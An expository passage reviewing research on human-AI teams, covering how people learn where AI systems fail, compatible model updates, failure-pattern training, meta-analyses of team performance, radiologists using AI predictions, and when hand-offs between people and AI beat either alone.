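Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with a game. Objects move along an assembly line, and an AI system called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player can accept the label or press a "compute" button to get the correct label. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one loses 16 cents, and computing earns nothing, so accepting pays only when Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. The rule for what counts as defective was random, so players could earn money only by learning when Marvin fails. The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game.

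Marvin failed on every small circle, and one player learned this in stages. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its labels for small blue ones. After several more losses, the player began overriding Marvin on the blue ones too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that color didn't matter. Most of the player's mistakes came before round 45.

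Players scored higher when a single combination of features described all of Marvin's errors (such as red squares) than when two were needed (such as red squares and small circles). Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased. For a given number of visible features, though, scores rose when the description of the errors included more of them. A rule about small red circles is harder to work out than a rule about circles, but it covers fewer objects.

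Players struggled most when Marvin made errors on both sides of the boundary. If Marvin was always correct on objects outside it, players learned when to trust Marvin, even when it erred on only 85% or 70% of the objects inside. They learned more slowly at these lower error rates, but the share making the best choice still rose toward 100%. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, that share stayed close to 50% throughout.

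The payoffs may explain part of this last result. In the version with errors on both sides, accepting a label outside the boundary earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents in the other versions, so players had less reason to learn when to trust Marvin. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out careless ones, which probably makes people look better at learning boundaries than they are.

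Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider giving up a little accuracy for errors that are easier to learn. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and its errors are scattered unpredictably, while another is right 88% of the time and errs only on one recognizable kind of case. A person who gets 80% of every kind of case right does best with the first system by accepting all its answers, so 90% of the final answers are right. With the second, the person can take over the 12% of cases where it errs and get 80% of those right, which raises the total to 97.6%.

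### When an update moves the boundary

People who have learned where one version of an AI system fails will use what they learned with the next version. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper, studies what happens when that knowledge is out of date. An update is fully compatible if the new version is right in every case where the old one was.

Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, and the user can recognize the 200 it gets wrong. The user accepts the 800 correct answers and handles the other 200 cases alone, getting 160 right, so the team scores 96%. An update then fixes 150 of the old errors but introduces 50 new ones among the cases the user trusts. The AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but a user who keeps the old habits now accepts 50 wrong answers, and the team's score falls to 91%. A compatible update could also reach 90%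 by fixing 100 of the old errors and adding none. The team would then still score 96% if the user kept the old habits, and could reach 98% if the user learned which cases the update had fixed.

The companion paper reports the same effect with real players. After players learned the boundary, some received a compatible update and others an incompatible one. Compatible updates raised team performance. A more accurate but incompatible update led to lower performance than no update, because players had to relearn the boundary. Performance later stabilized again, so the harm depends on how often updates arrive and how quickly people relearn.

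Developers can train for compatibility with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but usually less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fits this penalty to each user, because an error matters only to users who meet that kind of case. Choosing the best personalized penalty for each user improved the tradeoff between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, but the gains ranged from under 4% for one group of users to over 60% for another.

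### Generalizing from one answer to another

Marvin's players had a handful of features to consider, but a language model's users can ask about anything. They can't test it on everything, so they have to generalize from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function, written b(x | x′, f). It is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after that person has seen its answer to another question, x′.

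These beliefs affect how well a model performs in use, because people choose which questions to give it. If h(x | f) is the share of a model's use that goes to question x, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise, the model's accuracy in use is

Σ h(x | f) · t(x)

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, so a model that can answer everything its rival can, and more, never scores lower. In use, different models get different questions. Vafa and colleagues describe a weak model that can do only arithmetic and a stronger one that can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The weak model's user gives it only arithmetic, but the stronger model's user concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question.

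With 100 questions of each kind, the weak model gets 100 right and none wrong, while the stronger one gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The stronger model's accuracy in use is only 67%, but it gives twice as many correct answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, the stronger model is worth 200 − 100α and the weak one 100, so the stronger model is worse only when α is above 1.

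To measure how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and mathematics to puzzles designed to be hard for language models. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's belief about the other, so after each stage of the survey the researchers trained a model to predict which pairs would change beliefs and showed those more often.

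People's generalizations were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, predicted which pairs changed people's beliefs with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the earlier answer was right. Wrong answers seemed to affect people more than right ones. BERT predicted a 46% chance that someone would change their mind after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

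Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when people are confident on questions the model answers correctly and doubtful on those it gets wrong, with doubt weighted by α. Someone who considers a mistake α times as bad as a success is good should use the model only if they think the chance it will be right is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The table gives the scores of four of the models at different thresholds.

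| Threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, had the best score at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. However, the reversal is small. GPT-4 still had the best score at 90%, and at 99% it differed from Alpaca by only 0.013. The score at 99% depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers, and people's estimated belief in a wrong answer was a little over 60% for both models.

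The survey also left out much of what real users know. Participants judged an unnamed model from a single answer, whereas someone who uses a model every day has seen many answers and probably heard about its weaknesses. All eight models are now far behind the best ones, and the specific failures are dated. Llama-2, for instance, kept track of which positions soccer players had swapped in one question and failed on a nearly identical one. But the argument about selection still applies to any system whose successes lead people to trust it on questions it can't answer.

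### Teaching people the failure patterns

If people generalize badly on their own, someone could teach them where a system fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, proposed that developers describe to users how a system performs on particular groups of cases. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, generated such lessons automatically. In their earlier work, participants had to describe the patterns themselves. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better.

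The method starts with cases that have correct answers, the AI's answers, answers from people working alone, and a record of when untrained people chose to rely on the AI. It then proceeds in four steps:

1. Group the cases. An embedding model turns each image or text into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together. An algorithm then searches for regions where people's existing habits lead to avoidable errors. If people make 30 errors on a group of images and would make only 12 by always accepting the AI's answer, teaching them to do so could save 18.
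2. Describe each group. A language model sees 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a description that separates them. The algorithm then finds cases that the description fits wrongly, and the language model revises it. One description began as highways at night in various kinds of weather and, after two revisions, specified that the highways were uncongested.
3. Teach. The user answers an example from the region with the AI's answer on display, learns who was right, and then reads the description along with advice to rely on the AI or ignore it. Users repeat the lessons they got wrong.
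4. Test the user on new cases with the AI's help.

In one study, people judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. The AI was right 78% of the time and people alone 72%. Training raised the team's accuracy by 5.2%. In the other study, people answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 69% of the time. Training had no effect, and showing people the advice during the task without training them first made their results worse.

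A test with artificial data suggests a weakness in the first step. Mozannar and colleagues simulated people and AI systems with known strengths and weaknesses, such as an AI that is good at daytime images and bad at highways, and checked whether the algorithm could recover those groups. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored between 0.02 and 0.17. The other methods they tried scored at most 0.11. Following the advice for a region may reduce errors even if the region doesn't match the true pattern, but a person who learns a description of the wrong region will misapply it.

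### Why the lessons failed for language models

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, went through the steps of this method to find out why it hadn't worked for language models. Their first question was whether there was anything to teach. They judged a possible failure pattern, such as "linear equations in one variable", by two numbers:

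coverage = wrong answers that fit the pattern / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

In the thousand cases of section 1, the AI system made 150 errors. If a pattern fits 60 cases, and the AI got 40 of them wrong and 20 right, the coverage is 40/150, or 27%, and the error ratio is 40/20, or 2. A vague pattern such as "complex problems" might fit 500 cases and include 120 of the errors. Its coverage would be 80%, but its error ratio would be 120/380, or 0.32. Users who didn't use the AI for these cases would lose 380 right answers to avoid 120 wrong ones.

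Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three. They used existing labels, such as school subjects and curriculum standards, as candidate patterns. Several qualified for GPT-3.5. Two health subjects accounted for 36.7% of its errors on health questions, and five curriculum standards accounted for 37.6% of its errors on a set of school mathematics problems. A lack of teachable patterns therefore can't explain the earlier failure.

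The same figures are less encouraging for better models. GPT-4o had only one qualifying pattern on the school mathematics problems, and it covered 11.2% of the errors. A user who learned and applied it perfectly would still have no warning of the other 89%. The labels may miss other patterns, but as a model improves, its remaining errors may become too scattered to form patterns that people can be taught.

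The next question was whether automatic methods find the patterns that do exist. A language model graded how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its grades agreed closely with a person's. The method of Mozannar and colleagues did not average above 3.25 for any model and dataset, and descriptions that score 3 often omit key details. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common did better in most cases, with averages from 2.9 to 4.5. The grading checked only whether the known patterns appeared among the descriptions, so a method could produce misleading descriptions without losing points.

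Stringham and colleagues questioned judging the teaching by team accuracy, since someone who knows that the AI is likely to be wrong may have no better answer. They reran the study of multiple-choice questions with the same automatically generated lessons, but asked participants only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 participants were better at predicting where the AI would fail. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is conventionally a large effect.

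That result is weaker than it looks because the study had no control group and participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after a pilot in which only two of six online workers seemed to understand the task. Participants without graduate training in computer science improved by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others, which suggests that the lessons might help ordinary users more. But those participants also came from the researchers' own network.

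The lessons could mislead participants on some subjects. Participants' accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Stringham and colleagues found that participants had applied the lessons' descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the weaknesses in the lessons. Participants may have reasoned that the AI is safe to use when no known weakness applies, or they may have improved through practice. Only a control group could distinguish these explanations.

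People can understand how an AI system works without knowing where it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes made suggestions containing deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes. Half watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other half also learned how it works. Those who learned how it works found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions and left more grammatical errors in their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made them trust it too much. Their pilot with eight people had found the opposite. Flawed suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked and 22% of those accepted by the rest. The main study is larger, but the reversal is still a reason to be cautious about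 its result.

### Why everyday use teaches people little

Marvin's players learned after every round whether they had been right to trust it, but chatbot users usually get no such feedback. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The user clearly signaled a problem in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

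The 79% of failures classed as invisible can include ones the user noticed, because a failure also counts as invisible when the user sees that an answer is useless and leaves without comment. Abrupt departures of this kind were the most common type. Also, 63% of the conversations were a single question and answer, so the user never wrote anything that could have signaled a problem. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The most harmful failures for learning an error boundary are what Potts and Sudhof call the "confidence trap", in which the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. The user then counts the failure as a success and trusts the system more on similar questions.

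Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where errors are often easy to verify and many users are experts. Programmers therefore have a better chance of learning from experience where an AI system fails than people who ask it for general information.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the original questions to four newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the test ended with the model's answer, so no user could object. The drop in failures matters more for learning, because it leaves users fewer examples of where the system fails. If one answer in ten is wrong and the user recognizes a fifth of the errors, a hundred questions provide only two examples.

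The kinds of problem also changed. The older models' original answers drifted off topic 3.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's never did. But the newer model gave more than the user had asked for in 27.9% of cases, up from 17.2%. Someone who had learned the older models' weaknesses would expect some off-topic answers and underestimate how often the newer model gives too much.

Even when people see errors, they may not adjust their reliance enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each success.

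Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people had expected to succeed as often as the tool did in the demonstration, their best bids would have been 45, 35 and 25 cents. People bid less after seeing more errors, but the drop was 6 cents rather than 20. Doubts about their own ability could explain part of the gap, since they had to write the instructions themselves.

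Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because easy failures are surprising and make a tool seem unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, participants' opinions of how well AI would perform for them fell more after easy failures. Earlier work by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss had similarly found that people judge a system to be less accurate when it errs on easy tasks.

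To explain this, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between whether a system's strengths match people's expectations and whether people can see clearly what those strengths are. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet everyone knows what to use it for. People in the experiment may have found it as easy to notice that the tool failed on simple diagrams as that it failed on complex ones. This agrees with the Marvin results, in which players could learn an arbitrary boundary if it was simple and consistent. But the experiment's main comparison was of average bids, which measure how much people relied on the tool, not whether they relied on it for the right diagrams. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI errors.

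### Publishing success rates by kind of task

A developer with enough data can spare users some of this learning by publishing how often its system succeeds at each kind of task. OpenAI did this for the coding agents its researchers use in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed without human help an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If every task that needed help counts as an error, the error ratios are 0.27 and 3.0, so only the second kind of task would exceed the threshold that Stringham and colleagues used.

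A researcher can use these figures immediately, without first losing time on failed attempts, but they are only averages. An agent that fails on 21% of one kind of task and 75% of another makes errors on both sides of the boundary, and its errors are less consistent than those of the version of Marvin that players couldn't learn. The profile helps a researcher decide which kinds of task to hand over, but not predict which 21% of the monitoring tasks the agent will fail.

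Knowledge of where an AI system fails also goes out of date quickly. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate of AI agents doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A researcher who learned in March to do all the longer tasks by hand might still be doing so in October, when an agent could finish about a third of them alone.

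## The case for giving the whole task to the better party

Every arrangement described so far needs a failure predictor that someone has to build and keep up to date. The skeptical alternative is to give the whole task to whichever party is more accurate overall, which requires knowing only each party's overall accuracy. Skeptics can accept that the two parties make different errors and that a perfect hand-off rule would exploit this to gain 11 points in the thousand cases of section 1, but argue that a real predictor rarely captures enough of that gain to justify the data, upkeep and people's time it requires.

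The fact-checking test by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues in section 4 gives an idea of the human effort involved. Sending 280 sentences to human raters produced about 30 more correct verdicts, or one for every nine sentences, and several people had to check each sentence.

### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

Suppose a person and an AI system each give a probability that the answer to a question is "yes", and both are calibrated. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that combining the two probabilities, for example by averaging them or following whoever is more confident, is not guaranteed to be safe if the team has not studied either party's errors.

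The theorem covers any fixed rule that takes the two parties' probabilities and returns "yes" or "no". A rule is reliable if, on every possible set of cases, it gets at least as many right as the less accurate party. This is a low bar, since a useful team should beat the more accurate party. The theorem shows that a reliable rule always follows one particular party when both probabilities are strictly between 0% and 100%, except for ties at exactly 50%. A rule that sometimes sides with one party and sometimes with the other in that range will therefore do worse than both on some set of cases.

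Their proof includes a method for building such a set. The 22 cases below apply that method to a rule that averages the two probabilities and answers "yes" if the average is above 50%.

| Cases | Correct answer | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Average | Right if the person answers | Right if the AI answers | Right if the average decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
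| 2 | No | 80% | 33% | 57% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | Yes | 80% | 100% | 90% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | Yes | 100% | 33% | 67% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 33% | 80% | 57% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Yes | 100% | 80% | 90% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | Yes | 33% | 100% | 67% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | | | | | 19 | 19 | 18 |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. The person gives 80% in ten cases, eight of which have the answer "yes", and 33% in three cases, one of which has the answer "yes". The same is true of the AI system. Yet each party alone gets 19 cases right, while averaging the two or following the more confident one gets 18.

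The loss comes from the four cases in which one party gives 80% and the other 33%. A party's 80% is accurate across all the cases where it gives that probability, but the exceptions are exactly the cases where the other party gives 33%. Calibration describes each party's probabilities separately, so it doesn't show what a combination of them means.

A rule that answered "no" to this combination would get all 22 cases right, but it would do worse than either party alone on another set built the same way. In that set of 26 cases, the combination occurs eight times and the correct answer is "yes" each time, so the rule gets at most 18 cases right, while each party alone gets 21. The only safe policy for the combination is to side with the same party every time, regardless of which one gave the 80%.

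The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also covers only yes-or-no questions scored by the number of right answers. If the score is the squared error of the probabilities, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party.

Peng and colleagues identify two conditions that make successful combination possible. One is independence, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, where a majority vote beats any single juror if the jurors are each more often right than wrong and vote independently. Nobody can guarantee independence between a person and an AI system looking at the same case. The other is data on how the two parties' predictions and the correct answers occur together. Anyone with such records for the 22 cases would see that the correct answer is "no" when one party gives 80% and the other gives 33%. Learning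 to defer trains on such records, so Peng and colleagues' theorem is no objection to it. Their theorem only rules out a guarantee without the records, which are expensive to collect.

The one exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of 0% or 100%. It is then always right, so it is safe to follow, whatever the other party believes. One party can therefore make all the decisions while the other overrides only obvious errors. Giving 95% isn't enough, because that figure may be far off in the cases where the parties disagree.

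People are often wrong when they feel certain. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), online participants judged whether statements were true. Of the statements they rated certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated certainly true, 16% were false. Overriding the AI is safer when the person can verify the error, as with a sum that doesn't add up, than when they only feel sure.

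### Two meta-analyses

A mathematical worst case may be rare in practice, so the skeptic's position depends more on experiments. For *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, they converted each result to Hedges' g:

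g = J × (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the overestimate that small experiments tend to produce. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower.

The second analysis, whose overall result is in section 1, covers generative AI. It uses almost entirely different experiments and shows the same pattern.

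| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems studied | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with people alone | g = 0.64 (370 results) | g = 0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Team compared with the better party | g = −0.23 (370 results) | g = −0.35 (171 results) |
| 95% confidence interval for that comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| I² for that comparison | 97.7% | 93.8% |

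I² is the share of the variation between results that isn't due to chance in sampling participants. Here it is well over 90%, so nearly all of the variation reflects real differences between tasks, people and systems, and the averages poorly predict how any particular team will do.

The largest of these differences in the 2024 analysis was between experiments where the AI was better alone and those where the people were. Teams fell well short of the AI when it was better (g = −0.54), but they beat both parties when the people were better (g = 0.46). The skeptic's advice would therefore have been right on average for the first group of experiments and wrong for the second.

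Giving the whole task to the better party would have raised accuracy on one task that Cabrera, Perer and Hong studied (section 5) and lowered it on another. The AI system was right 73% of the time on both. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, so letting the AI do everything would have gained 4 points. They classified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help, so leaving the whole task to them would have lost 9 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain both results, but the experiments didn't test it.

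The kind of task mattered too. Teams did worse than the better party alone on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27). They did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (g = 0.19), but that gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, so the overall average mostly reflects those.

The comparison also slightly favors the better party, because the researchers identify it from the same results they are comparing. When two parties are about equally good, whichever happened to do better in the experiment counts as the better party, but a manager has to choose in advance, without those results.

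AI agents did almost all the work for the 2026 analysis. They screened 15,495 records by title and abstract, kept 2,403 for closer review, included 420 papers and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different developer recheck samples of 30. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are reassuring but small, and two models can make the same mistake.

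The limited evidence on the AI working alone is a larger concern than the automation. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow a comparison with the better party, and they come from 54 experiments. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20. It remains statistically significant, so its direction looks reliable, but its size looks uncertain. Researchers who test the AI alone may also choose tasks on which they expect it to do well.

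### Radiologists with AI predictions

The meta-analyses show that teams often do worse than the better party alone, but they don't explain why. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues investigated the reasons in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In their study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For some patients, they also saw an AI system's predictions, the clinical history, or both. The study treated the average judgment of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

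The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC for telling patients with a condition from those without it was 0.85. The best statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' own had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists had information that the AI lacked. Seeing the clinical history made their judgments more accurate. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

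Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a radiologist revises a belief:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

The odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The weights b and d are both 1 for someone who combines the information perfectly, provided that "evidence from the AI" counts only what the radiologist didn't already know. In the version that best fit the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. In that version, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

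Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow puts the probability at 50%. The AI system detects the same shadow and also gives 50%. It has added no information, so the radiologist should stay at 50%. But on its own, the AI's prediction looks like evidence for the condition, since it raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1. A radiologist who counted it as new evidence at full weight would go up to 80%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist goes up to 59%, which is still too high. Counting the same evidence twice makes the AI's advice harmful, whereas underweighting the advice would only have reduced its benefit.

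The group then calculated whether, given the AI's prediction, each X-ray should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They studied airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, and put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 per patient. If missing a case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the information perfectly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI assistance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

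This is strong evidence against having both parties work on every case, but it supports the skeptic only when errors do little harm. When errors do serious harm, the best policy is to divide the cases between the parties, which is a hand-off. The group calculated this policy from the experiment's results but didn't test it. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them as well as they read the mixed set in the experiment.

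Which party was better also depended on the radiologist. The AI system beat 78% of the radiologists, but roughly one in five did better than the AI. A hospital that wanted to follow the skeptic's advice would have to compare each radiologist's accuracy with the AI's, and do so again whenever the AI system changed.

### Advice and routing

The main reply to the skeptic is that most of these experiments didn't test hand-offs. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Such experiments measure how well people use advice. A negative average is evidence against letting people decide when to rely on the AI, but only weak evidence about a rule that assigns each case to one party before anyone answers.

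Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their four results average 0.22 relative to the better party, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a considerable loss or a very large gain. The 2026 analysis draws on more evidence and found that teams did better relative to the better party when people and the AI divided the labor (p = 0.031), for example by handling different subtasks. This is only an association, since experiments with a division of labor may differ in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 is modest support. Dividing a task into parts also differs from routing whole cases, which is what a failure predictor does.

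Another reply is that the people in these experiments had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback. Teams that got feedback scored slightly above the better party on average (g = 0.12), and teams without it scored below (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

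This fits the Marvin results in section 5, where players got feedback after every round. But no experiment in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so the difference could come from the tasks. If feedback is the cause, the reply applies only to jobs that provide feedback, and a radiologist, for example, may never learn whether a reading was correct.

Average accuracy can also hide cases where the party that is worse overall does better. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared individual radiologists with algorithms on chest X-rays. For three of the five conditions, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms on average, yet at least two of them did better on a sizable minority of patients. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so access to the patient's history might have widened their advantage. If those patients have the most dangerous conditions,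 giving every case to the algorithm could do more harm than its overall accuracy suggests.

The fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, because it compared routing with giving the AI the whole task. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that the statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. People did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, because they didn't follow it closely enough, but they did better when it was in between. When the AI gave 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time.

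The researchers used this curve of people's accuracy at each AI probability, a simple failure predictor, to work out the best routing rule. The AI decides the cases where it is confident, and people decide the rest after seeing its probability. They predicted that this rule would be 75.1% accurate, or 74.8% if people didn't see the probability. They then tested these two designs and three others on new participants. All five came within 1.6 percentage points of their predicted accuracy, and the best routing rule did significantly better than the AI alone.

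The hand-off therefore worked, but it gained less than two points over giving the AI everything, and it took people's time on every uncertain case. The researchers also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best rule would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before, and the team would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

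## Do people and AI systems fail on different cases?

A hand-off can gain as little as the fact-checking rule in section 6 for either of two reasons. The person and the AI system may fail on mostly the same cases, or they may fail on different cases but the team follows the wrong one too often to benefit. A better failure predictor can help mainly in the second situation, because choosing between two answers matters only when one is right and the other is wrong.

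### Eight ways a joint decision can turn out

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) separates these problems by recording whether three answers were right: the person's unaided answer, the AI's answer, and the person's final answer after seeing the AI's. The eight possible combinations are called reliance patterns. The table shows how often each occurred when radiologists read knee MRI scans.

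| Radiologist's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

The radiologists alone were right on 76% of the 1,548 decisions, the AI on 80% and the team on 77%. The radiologist and the AI were both wrong on only 83 decisions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have been right on the other 1,465, or 94.6%. Campagner and colleagues don't report this figure, but it follows from their counts. Exactly one of the two was right on 507 decisions, and the team's final answer matched the correct one on 248 of them, or 49%, which is about what choosing between the two answers at random would achieve.

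To see where the team fell behind the AI, set aside the decisions on which the final answer and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong. The rest account for the whole difference:

team's right answers − AI's right answers = (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46

The first bracket covers the decisions where a radiologist overruled the AI, rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. The second covers the odd cases where the radiologist and the AI agreed at first but the final answer was different. The same subtraction for the radiologists alone gives

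team's right answers − radiologists' right answers = (46 − 21) + (1 − 11) = 15

Campagner and colleagues turn the first bracket of each equation into a condition. Human Correction holds if the AI is wrong more often than right when the two disagree and the final answer matches the person's. Algorithmic Correction holds if the person is wrong more often than right when they disagree and the final answer matches the AI's. In the knee study, Human Correction failed because the AI was wrong 202 times and right 238 times in the first situation. Algorithmic Correction held because people were wrong 46 times and right 21 times in the second.

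If the team always keeps an answer that the person and the AI agree on, the second bracket is zero in both equations. The team then achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold, which is the paper's main theorem. When the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person. If the team sometimes abandons agreed answers, each correction has to be large enough to cover the net loss from doing so. The theorem only accounts for gains and losses, so it can be used to find where a team went wrong, but not to work out how to build a better one.

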